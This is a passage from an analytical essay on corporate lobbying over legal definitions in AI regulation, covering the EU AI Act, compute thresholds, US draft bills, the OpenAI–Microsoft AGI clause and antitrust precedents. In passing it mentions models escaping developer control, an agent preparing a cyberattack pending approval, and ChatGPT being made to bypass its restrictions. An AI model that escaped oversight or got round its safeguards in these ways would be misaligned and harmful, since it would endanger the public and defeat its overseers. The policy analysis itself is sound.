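An obvious weakness of GM's method was that the companies it excluded knew they were excluded. Google asked for an amendment within months and got one. The coalition opposed bills in other states that copied the method, and legislators heard from both sides.

A definition that sets a high bar for autonomy attracts less opposition from competitors because it exempts their products too. Other carmakers could also sell Level 2 systems without joining California's testing programme. In the earlier two-firm example, such a definition would protect the incumbent's existing 400 but not raise it to 900. Those with reason to object are bystanders, campaigners and officials, who usually have less money at stake and know less about the product. California's DMV accepted Tesla's description for years before saying it was reconsidering.

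A legal definition can exempt a firm's own product while restricting a rival's. Waymo and Tesla were both working on self-driving cars, but only Waymo's fell under the testing rules, because its safety drivers were testing an autonomous system and Tesla's customers were officially driving. Waymo had to publish how often its drivers took over. An AI company could gain in the same way from a law that covered only agents sold as unsupervised, if its own agent did the same work but its terms of service told customers to supervise it.

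Legislators can test whether a definition sets the bar too high by asking for an existing product that it covers. The old British definition of autonomous weapons would have failed this test. The test does not work for a ban on superintelligence, which targets something nobody has built yet. Legislators would instead have to ask what change to a current product would bring it under the ban, and whether the seller could avoid the ban by adding an off switch or telling users to supervise the product.

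## How companies have lobbied on definitions in AI law

Companies have lobbied over the definitions in general AI laws since at least 2022. These laws and drafts mostly impose duties on general AI models without banning them. Some of the best records concern the European Union's AI Act, because journalists can request the documents that companies send to EU officials.

The EU AI Act places strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's original draft classified systems by their intended use. According to the Mozilla Foundation, this would have automatically kept systems designed without a specific use out of the high-risk category, effectively exempting the developers of chatbots like ChatGPT from several requirements. Researchers including Timnit Gebru and Sarah Myers West objected to this in a policy brief, and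 57 people and institutions signed in support.

### OpenAI and the high-risk category

Later drafts suggested instead that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and raised concerns about this, according to the Commission's record. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper, which *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

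OpenAI's paper also opposed a proposed amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI wanted the amendment dropped because another part of the Act already required companies to label such content. It also wanted exemptions in education and employment, so that an AI could draft a job description, or exam questions for a person to select from, without being classed as high-risk.

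The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. This version no longer contained the wording that made general-purpose systems inherently high-risk, or the amendment on human-like content. Parliament had also added an exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said "they got what they asked for".

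The documents prove that OpenAI made the requests, but not that the requests caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar things, and OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked it for comments. Parliament still regulated general models, under a new category of "foundation models" for powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. These had fewer duties than high-risk systems, and OpenAI supported the category.

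OpenAI's argument about job descriptions is reasonable, because a program that drafts one does much less harm when it fails than a program that rejects applicants. But someone still has to carry the high-risk duties, and Microsoft and Google argued that it should be the company that applies a general model to a high-risk purpose. Under that rule, a firm with 12 employees that builds software on GPT-3 to sort job applications would have to meet the duties for a model it did not train and could not inspect. A definition that excludes the general model therefore moves costs from a large company to its smaller customers. It does not hurt rival developers, because they would get the same exemption.

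### Mistral and the position of November 2023

Parliament's version was its opening position in negotiations with the EU's member governments. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules on foundation models on 18 November 2023. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. Developers would face penalties only after systematic breaches of the codes and an assessment of what had gone wrong, according to Euractiv (2023). An anonymous parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war".

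The three governments wanted to regulate applications. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that the law would then cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. This is another choice between regulating components and regulating whole systems, and in this case the company that made the component would have gained.

France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect. TIME reported that Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had both argued against regulating foundation models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who was President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the company's lobbying. As minister, he had called for more regulation of AI. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

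Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, collected evidence of the companies' access to policymakers. Mistral, which had 22 employees, met the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy a little over two months after it started. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had said something one week and heard the president make an announcement based on it the next. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate the uses of AI models and not the models themselves. The German government then took the same position.

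This is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between what a company requested and what a law says, but it still has gaps. Germany's economy ministry had its own reasons to favour a national AI industry, and governments also invite companies they already agree with to meetings. European industry lobbied widely against rules on foundation models, while the creative sector supported them because it wanted to know what material developers had used to train their models.

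The final negotiations in December 2023 lasted 36 hours. The negotiators kept binding rules for models, which the three governments had opposed, but removed most of the duties that Parliament wanted. General-purpose models faced transparency duties, and only models above a compute threshold faced heavier ones. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, which is long out of date. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's director, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

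Mistral and Aleph Alpha had argued against rules for any foundation model, including OpenAI's. The threshold came out of a compromise, and nobody has documented that either company asked for it. The result resembles what Salop and Scheffman described because the heavier duties fell on a much larger competitor of Mistral's.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to many people involved in the AI Act, the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The investment came after the negotiations, and the timing alone does not prove an arrangement. The American companies may have eased off because they expected Mistral to win.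 Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes their earlier lobbying to limit the rules on both foundation models and high-risk AI.

### The Commission's number for generality

The enacted law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is functional, and "significant" is open to dispute, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that added a numerical criterion. *EU Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, compared the guidelines with the working paper the Commission had put out for consultation earlier that year. The last column below is inferred from the changes and does not record what anyone requested.

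| Point | Working paper | Final guidelines | Likely to gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that suggests a general-purpose model | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations | Developers of small models |
| Effect of passing the line, for a model that generates text or images | The model counts as general-purpose unless the developer proves otherwise | The result is only an indication | Developers of large models with narrow abilities |
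| The original developer retrains its own model | This could create a new model | It is always the same model | Developers that update their models often |

Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 2 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^22 operations. The working paper would have required its developer to show that the model was not general-purpose, but the model falls below the threshold in the final guidelines.

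The threshold has exceptions in both directions. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model above it is still outside the definition if it can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech. A model below it can be general-purpose if it is competent at enough tasks. Because the Commission combined a numerical threshold with a functional definition, a small developer can estimate where it stands without hiring a lawyer, and a company with an unusual product can still argue its case.

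In comments on the draft, BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, warned that a rigid compute threshold created legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covered. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, also disliked using compute alone, but it considered the 10^22 threshold sufficient for the time being. So at least one trade group did not ask for the tenfold increase. The Commission had examined more existing models before it settled on the higher figure, and that may fully explain the increase.

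A company that retrains another company's model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original will normally become the provider of a new model, with duties limited to its changes. For example, if a model was trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, a company that adapts it with 1.5 × 10^24 more becomes a provider, while the original developer could do the same work without creating a new model. This is defensible because the original developer already has duties for the model, but it makes heavy adaptation slightly more expensive for outsiders.

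The guidelines also accept compute estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on the heavier duties. If the same margin applies there, a developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations could report 7.7 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold can contest the classification, but it has to prove its case, and it may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

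One 2025 lobbying submission proposed raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 training operations, arguing that it covered less capable models than legislators had intended. That may be true, since developers now get more from the same compute. The change would exempt a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations but not one trained on 2 × 10^26, so developers just behind the leaders would benefit most.

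Existing products also received an advantage. Models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and their developers do not have to retrain them where that is not feasible. A newcomer that released a similar model a week after the cutoff had to comply from the start. Laws often give existing products extra time for good reasons, but here two years may be most of a model's commercial life.

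### Revenue lines and carve-outs in American drafts

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It proposes transparency duties and independent audits for developers of "frontier models". A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. None of the five invented products in the earlier comparison reaches that figure, and the drug-design model would be outside the definition at any size because it was not designed for general output.

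The compute count includes the first training run and any later training by the developer. The definition does not mention the compute of larger models used as teachers, or the compute that customers use. A company that makes small models from large ones would benefit from this.

The draft also makes a company a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and a "large" one only if they had more than $500 million. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, but an older company with an identical model and $60 million in revenue would be. If the start-up launched its product in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would become a frontier developer in January 2028.

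Treating two equally dangerous models differently is normally a sign of a strategic definition, but here the difference favours the newcomer, so an incumbent seems unlikely to be behind it. A simpler explanation is that legislators did not want to burden small firms and used revenue to identify them. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though, because a company can spend billions of dollars before its first sale.

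The definition of "affiliate" covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary" but does not clearly mention direct ownership. Read literally, it might leave a laboratory with $30 million in revenue below the threshold even if a company with $100 billion owned it outright. A court might well read the clause more broadly, and the sponsors can still correct it.

Under another definition, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. A model with enough customers to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass, while one that brings only $2 billion would fail, although both are equally dangerous. The companies with the most customers would benefit from this definition, whether or not any of them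 suggested it.

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk draws a rough line between tools and general AI. It covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, but includes cyberattacks only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". A company whose agent prepared an attack and waited for someone to approve it could argue that the attack did not count. As with medical software and the office assistant, much would depend on what "meaningful" requires.

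The text does not show who asked for these words. It has a section on federalizing state laws that regulate AI model development. A company that obtained a favourable definition in Congress might therefore not have to win it again state by state, as GM tried to do with self-driving taxis.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, would require developers of AI chatbots to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Its definition leaves out a program that both gives only "contextualized replies" and is unable to respond on topics outside a narrow specified purpose. An airline's refund assistant would probably be excluded, but many such assistants run on general models that the seller has instructed to refuse other subjects. Perrigo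 notes that researchers have got ChatGPT to bypass its own restrictions, so a court would have to decide whether a model that refuses to discuss something is "unable" to discuss it. A seller of customer-service software would prefer the test to depend on the instructions given to the model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic had privately proposed to Congress. According to Truthout's summary of the report, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would let the federal government stop the release or operation of a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

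Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would decide whether these conditions existed, and AI companies could end up paying their salaries. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be stopped, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order it.

Anthropic replied that the bill represented its Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June, and that these were "sensible policies" Congress should adopt. The framework was public, which is a fair point in its favour because outsiders could compare it with the bill. Truthout sides with those who want stricter rules, and quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who doubted that the risks would be addressed unless companies' incentives changed. She made that remark in the summer, about regulation in general.

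Unlike the definitions in the proposed bans, Anthropic's trigger depends on how much harm a model threatens to do, so a company can sell a fully autonomous system as long as nobody shows that a disaster is near. Under S. 5493, the Sanders–Casar bill in the Senate, a system can be banned for its abilities alone. Anthropic's trigger is also hard to apply to harm that builds up. If a model caused ten accidents that each seriously injured 20 people, the total would be 200, but a company could argue that no single risk had reached the threshold of 50.

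The figures closely match those in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. That draft is dated 2 June, and Anthropic says it began promoting its framework the same month, so it is unclear from the resemblance who borrowed from whom, or whether both took the figures from elsewhere. The trigger has no exemption that would favor Anthropic's products over a competitor's. It would make any developer's model harder to stop, an advantage Anthropic would share with the rest of the industry.

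### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how companies treat a definition of AGI when they have money at stake. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. For years, the partnership had a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's announcements.

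OpenAI's public definition of AGI was too vague for such a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Aguirre describes this figure as revenue, but profit is a harder test because a company can have high revenue and still lose money.

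The definition protected Microsoft, because a system that could do every office job in the world would still not be AGI under the contract if OpenAI could not make enough money from it. Each year of delay in meeting the definition was worth as much to Microsoft as a year of the licence.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft then agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They also made less of their deal depend on such a declaration. Microsoft took a 27 per cent stake, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

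TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft can now pursue AGI without OpenAI, which their earlier contract had forbidden. The two companies had therefore already agreed to a private ban on building AGI, which bound Microsoft for OpenAI's benefit.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes, as The Verge did, that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. If so, when OpenAI's president said in September that Astra might qualify as AGI, nothing in the contract depended on whether it did. The two companies had good lawyers and full access to the technology, and they still replaced the definition with dates. A legislature that wants to ban general AI cannot do the same, because a date does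 not distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one.

### Exclusion or escape

Critics of AI regulation often suspect that large companies support it to shut out smaller developers and those who publish open-weight models. They can point to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke licences. Licensing costs a company with a large legal department relatively little, but complying could be almost impossible for people who release a model for free and can't control what users do with it.

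Some wording supports the suspicion that legal definitions favour companies that keep their model weights private. Obernolte and Trahan's draft gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that never publishes its weights avoids that trigger. But the same clause also covers new features, which hosted products add all the time, and there is a sound safety reason to reassess a model that nobody can recall. The EU went the other way and created exemptions for free and open-source models. Its 2025 guidelines let publishers add reasonable safety conditions to their licences without losing the exemption. Publishers can lose it by making money from the model in certain ways, so much depends on what counts as monetisation.

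The documented requests suggest that the companies were mostly trying to escape duties, and they did not ask the law to impose duties on a particular rival. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted the high-risk category to leave out general-purpose models, including their competitors'. The much smaller Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the same for foundation models. Anthropic's trigger would limit the government's power over every developer. Altman's proposed licence would have covered OpenAI itself.

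The two explanations are compatible, because a company can lobby for light rules and also prefer that any remaining rules fall on somebody else. In the earlier two-firm example, a ban on the rival more than doubled the incumbent's profit. The duties in the AI Act are mild compared with a ban, so companies had little to gain from excluding each other and plenty from a general exemption. Their lobbying so far is therefore weak evidence of how they would lobby if legislators were writing a ban.

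The public record is also incomplete in a way that favours the companies. OpenAI argued privately for narrower definitions while Altman publicly called for regulation. Its white paper became public only after a freedom of information request, nine months after the company sent it and six days after Parliament voted.

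## What competition law and classification procedures can stop

American courts seldom apply the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, to lobbying, even when the lobbyists want to destroy a competitor. The act forbids agreements between companies to restrain trade, and a company that sues under it and wins can collect three times its losses. A company that loses its market because a rival influenced a legal definition would probably find such a case hard to win.

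### Why antitrust law protects lobbying

The leading case came from the conflict between trucks and trains that Stigler studied. In 1951 Pennsylvania's legislature took up a "Fair Truck Bill" that would have allowed heavier loads. A group of 24 railroads had hired a public relations firm to campaign against truckers, and the governor vetoed the bill. The firm wrote most of the campaign's material but presented it as the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups.

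Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued the railroads. The trial judge found the railroads' campaign malicious and fraudulent. The truckers had used the same tactic, but he excused them because they had mostly sought laws that would help them rather than hurt the railroads.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against the railroads. Justice Black wrote that companies may join together to persuade a legislature or an executive to create a monopoly, because a representative government needs to hear what people want and the Constitution protects the right to petition it. It did not matter that the railroads wanted to eliminate the truckers or that they used deception. A company that asks Congress to exempt its own AI product therefore has the same protection as one that asks Congress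 to ban a rival's.

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that companies may lawfully work together to influence public officials, even if they intend to eliminate competition. Lawyers call this protection Noerr-Pennington immunity. In a 1972 case about trucking companies, the Court extended it to petitions to agencies and courts, according to a Middle Tennessee State University summary. The immunity would cover a company that wrote to a federal AI department to recommend a compute threshold.

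The immunity has an exception for shams, in which a company uses government proceedings to harm competitors and does not care what the government decides. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the defendants in the 1972 case had allegedly agreed to fight their rivals' applications for operating rights through hearings, rehearings and appeals. The Court would not protect companies that used such proceedings to bar competitors from the agencies and courts.

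An AI company could do something similar under the charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill by filing baseless objections to every application a rival made, and the rival might then have a case. But a company that lobbies for a definition usually wants the government to adopt it, so its lobbying is not a sham and it has a good defence, even if its aim is to get a rival's product banned.

Plaintiffs can still cite joint lobbying as evidence that companies made an illegal agreement about something else. In *AstraZeneca v. Mosaic Health*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Supreme Court to rule that belonging to the same trade association, or using the same lobbying firms, does not support an inference of conspiracy. The Chamber listed the case as pending in August 2026. The ruling the Chamber wants would make it harder for an excluded AI developer to build a case from its competitors' lobbying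 records.

### How steel companies kept plastic out of the electrical code

The immunity failed in a dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made a flexible plastic conduit. Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer of steel conduit. Builders mostly followed the National Electrical Code, which allowed steel. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include manufacturers, insurers, trade unions and firefighters, revises the code every three years.

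Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, later told the Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments. Insurers, inspectors and certification laboratories relied on it too. Carlon could not sell its product in most of the country unless the code allowed it.

Carlon proposed the change in 1978. The association's specialist panel first rejected the plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979, which left the decision to a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied and other steel companies agreed to recruit new members to vote against it. Allied paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The Supreme Court put the steel companies' total spending on their recruits at more than $100,000.

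Frankel did not dispute the recruiting. In his argument to the U.S. Supreme Court, transcribed in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), he said that Allied's 155 recruits included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and that the steel companies had 230 votes between them. On 20 May 1980 the members rejected the plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164.

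Carlon appealed within the association, lost at every stage, and sued in October 1981. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process and awarded $3.8 million, which the law would triple to $11.4 million. The trial judge cancelled the award because he thought the association was "akin to a legislature" and that Noerr therefore protected Allied. An appeals court disagreed, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two.

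In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the association had no official authority and that many of its members had a financial interest in restricting competition. The Court did not treat the association as a legislature, even though states routinely adopted its code. Allied's compliance with the association's rules did not shield it from antitrust liability, because the rules had no adequate safeguard against members with such an interest.

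Allied may have had a real safety concern. Frankel pointed out that both lower courts had found scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. When the association admitted the plastic to the code in 1984, it allowed it only in buildings of up to three storeys. The government's brief accepted that a company may generally give a standards body accurate information about the dangers of a competitor's product. Allied's mistake was to buy votes instead of relying on its evidence.

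Under the ruling, Carlon recovered only for the harm the code did in the market apart from its adoption into law, for instance because private buyers and inspectors followed it. Suppose a similar code costs an AI developer $100 million in profit, $80 million because states write the code into law and $20 million because insurers refuse to cover products outside it. The developer could claim the $20 million, tripled to $60 million, but probably nothing for the rest. Under a statutory ban on general AI, nearly all the harm would come from the law itself.

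Allied Tube would matter more for a plan like Aguirre's, in which company consortia help write the standards for "weak", "narrow" and "passive" AI. A company that packed a private consortium with its supporters could be liable for the standard's effects before any government adopted it, but could ask Congress for the same wording without that risk.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of its duties for high-risk systems to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is doing the work, and the Danish standards body hosts its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. A company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but in December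 of that year the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported a new delivery calendar.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, mostly through their LinkedIn profiles. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. The count relies on what people wrote about themselves, and the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the true shares may differ.

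National delegations cast the votes. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, invites local companies to take part through a national committee. A company with offices in several countries can join several committees, but trade unions and consumer groups that take part at the European level have no vote there. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had expressed similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, though they had to present their national committee's agreed position.

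There is no evidence that a company has used JTC 21 to exclude a rival's product. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, mainly accuses large companies of wanting weak standards. The standards set out how to comply with the Act, not which systems it covers, but they can still raise a rival's costs. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said that companies offer their own internal policies as starting drafts. If the committee adopted one, the company that wrote it would already comply, while all the others would have to change their policies.

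American antitrust rulings do not bind European courts. EU competition law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but a company does not make such an agreement merely by sending more people to meetings than its competitors. Karen Yeung and a co-author propose taking politically disputed standards away from private bodies and having the Commission oversee "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. That would make the process more accountable, although companies would then lobby the Commission.

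### Contesting a classification

A firm that cannot stop a definition may still be able to contest how officials apply it. American medical device law offers a model. The FDA normally places a new kind of device in its strictest class if nothing equivalent is on the market. The manufacturer can then file a De Novo request arguing that the device poses a low or moderate risk that specified safeguards would control. If the FDA agrees, it creates a less strictly regulated category, which competitors can enter by showing that their products are equivalent.

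This would suit a small AI developer with an unfamiliar design because it could argue about whether its system is dangerous instead of what "autonomous" means. But the developer would pay for evidence that its competitors could then use. A large company that applied first could propose safeguards that its own product already had, and later applicants would have to match them.

A manufacturer can also ask the FDA how it would classify a product before selling it. In Gonzalez and Newberger's account of wearables, the small companies that asked learned that they needed FDA review, while larger ones had sold similar watches without asking. An AI agency could remove this disadvantage for companies that ask by publishing each answer and applying it to everyone who sells a similar product.

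The AI Act also lets a developer argue about how dangerous its model is, by contesting the presumption of systemic risk. The developer must persuade the Commission that the model's particular characteristics make it safe enough, so a developer with a large but narrow model might succeed. A developer that loses faces heavier duties but can keep its product on the market.

Under a ban, the time an appeal takes would matter far more. Suppose a product would earn $40 million a year for two years before a newer one replaced it, and its developer has an even chance of winning an appeal. If the product must stay off the market during a one-year appeal, its expected revenue falls from $80 million to $20 million. A three-month limit on appeals would raise that to $35 million. Each further three months of delay would cost the developer $5 million on average, so a competitor would have a reason to send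 the agency long objections, which Noerr protects if they are genuine.

Appeals also do not help a firm that the definition plainly excludes. Under Michigan's self-driving law, a start-up that had driven 400,000 test miles had nothing to appeal because the law required 1 million. The sellers of indexed annuities defeated the SEC's rule by attacking its analysis of competition, but Congress, unlike an agency, does not have to justify a definition in that way.

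### Defining by risk

Legislators could also make the law harder for companies to exploit, for example by defining banned AI according to the harm it could do instead of its architecture. The tobacco case supports this, because cigar manufacturers would have gained nothing by adding weight if the tax had depended on harm.

A company can still try to influence what "risk" means. Some members of JTC 21 wanted to use existing international standards, which an industry-dominated committee had written. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that one of these standards defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sits on both committees said that the international definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it until Europeans considered using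 it in regulation.

Requiring proof of safety also favours companies with many customers. If a product has caused no accidents in *n* uses, its accident rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below one in a million, a company therefore needs 3 million uses without an accident. A company with a million customers who each use its product ten times a day would reach that number in less than eight hours. A start-up with 1,000 such customers would need 300 days, and if the law forbade sales before approval, it could not collect this evidence from customers at all.

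### Covering products that are easy to modify

S. 2938 includes AI that somebody could easily modify to meet its definition of superintelligence. The pipe tobacco case supports such a clause, because a definition based only on the tobacco in the package would not have covered what customers could do to it at home.

The clause mostly burdens publishers of open-weight models. A company that keeps its own weights private could pay researchers to turn a rival's open model into an autonomous agent over a weekend, then send the results to the regulator. Noerr would protect that too, and the public might benefit from the information.

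A regulator could reduce the bias by giving its own testers the same budget for every model, such as $5,000 of computing and a week of work. The testers would also have to be allowed to retrain private models, because a thief who stole the weights could do so. Companies with private models would argue that theft is unlikely, so the test is unfair to them. They would be partly right, and the regulator would have to decide how much their security counted.

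### Letting an agency update the thresholds

An agency can correct a poorly chosen number much sooner than a legislature can. Congress left the tax gaps between tobacco products in place for more than 16 years, while the European Commission raised its compute criterion for general-purpose models within months.

A process for correcting bad rules can also be used to change good ones. The FDA relaxed its policy on medical software in January 2026 without asking for public comment. The yearly adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill would give companies a regular chance to ask for changes.

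Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to stop a particular ability has to fall as developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as other developers catch up. A company can present either change as a technical correction and argue for the one that suits its next model.

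Legislators could limit this by writing a formula into the law. A threshold of 10^25 operations that halved every year would fall to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, and companies could not persuade an official to delay the reductions. They would try to influence the formula instead. If progress were slower than legislators expected, the law would eventually ban harmless products until Congress changed it.

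### An independent classifying body

Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the case for an independent judge when they agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The conduit dispute also offers some support for using one, because the specialist panel approved the plastic conduit before the packed meeting rejected it. But that panel was not fully independent, since industry groups also served on the panels that drafted the code, according to the government's brief.

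American law gives excluded firms some protection when a trade controls its own regulator. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a state agency run mainly by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling would not help firms excluded by a federal agency whose officials are neutral but depend on companies for information.

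That dependence is probably the easiest way for a large company to gain influence. The company can lend staff, supply testing software and argue for its own settings. It may also pay for the work, as AI companies might under Anthropic's proposed bill. In Europe, the consultancy Ernst & Young had assessed earlier draft standards for the Commission and also has people on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. A classifying body would need the same kind of rule, plus enough money to hire engineers whom AI companies also want.

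### Publishing drafting comments

Because the letters on the SEC's annuity rule were public, people could compare companies' positions with their sales and see that American Equity had proposed something close to the later exemption. OpenAI's requests on the AI Act became public only after the European Parliament had voted. Publishing comments lets competitors respond to lobbying in time, though it does not prevent lobbying.

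JTC 21 is much less open. Its members are not allowed to reveal who else takes part or whom they work for. When asked about the missing minutes and participant lists, the European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and part of the code that members must follow. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who took up the matter in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. ETUC explains that anyone in a member country with a stake in a draft standard can comment during the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body. By then, though, the working groups have already chosen the wording.

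A well-funded company can also overwhelm a comment process. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow its work and at most five write the standards. JTC 21 now has strict time limits for resolving comments. If a company sent 400 comments, a committee might have little time for three from a small firm. The company could also have consultants, customers and trade groups send similar comments in their own names, much as the railroads did in Pennsylvania. Consultants on JTC 21 do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

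A stronger rule would require commenters to name whoever paid for their comments, and drafters to publish each version of the text with the reasons for every change. Outsiders could then see when a company's wording first appeared, but they would still miss private conversations, like the Dust founder's dinner with President Macron.
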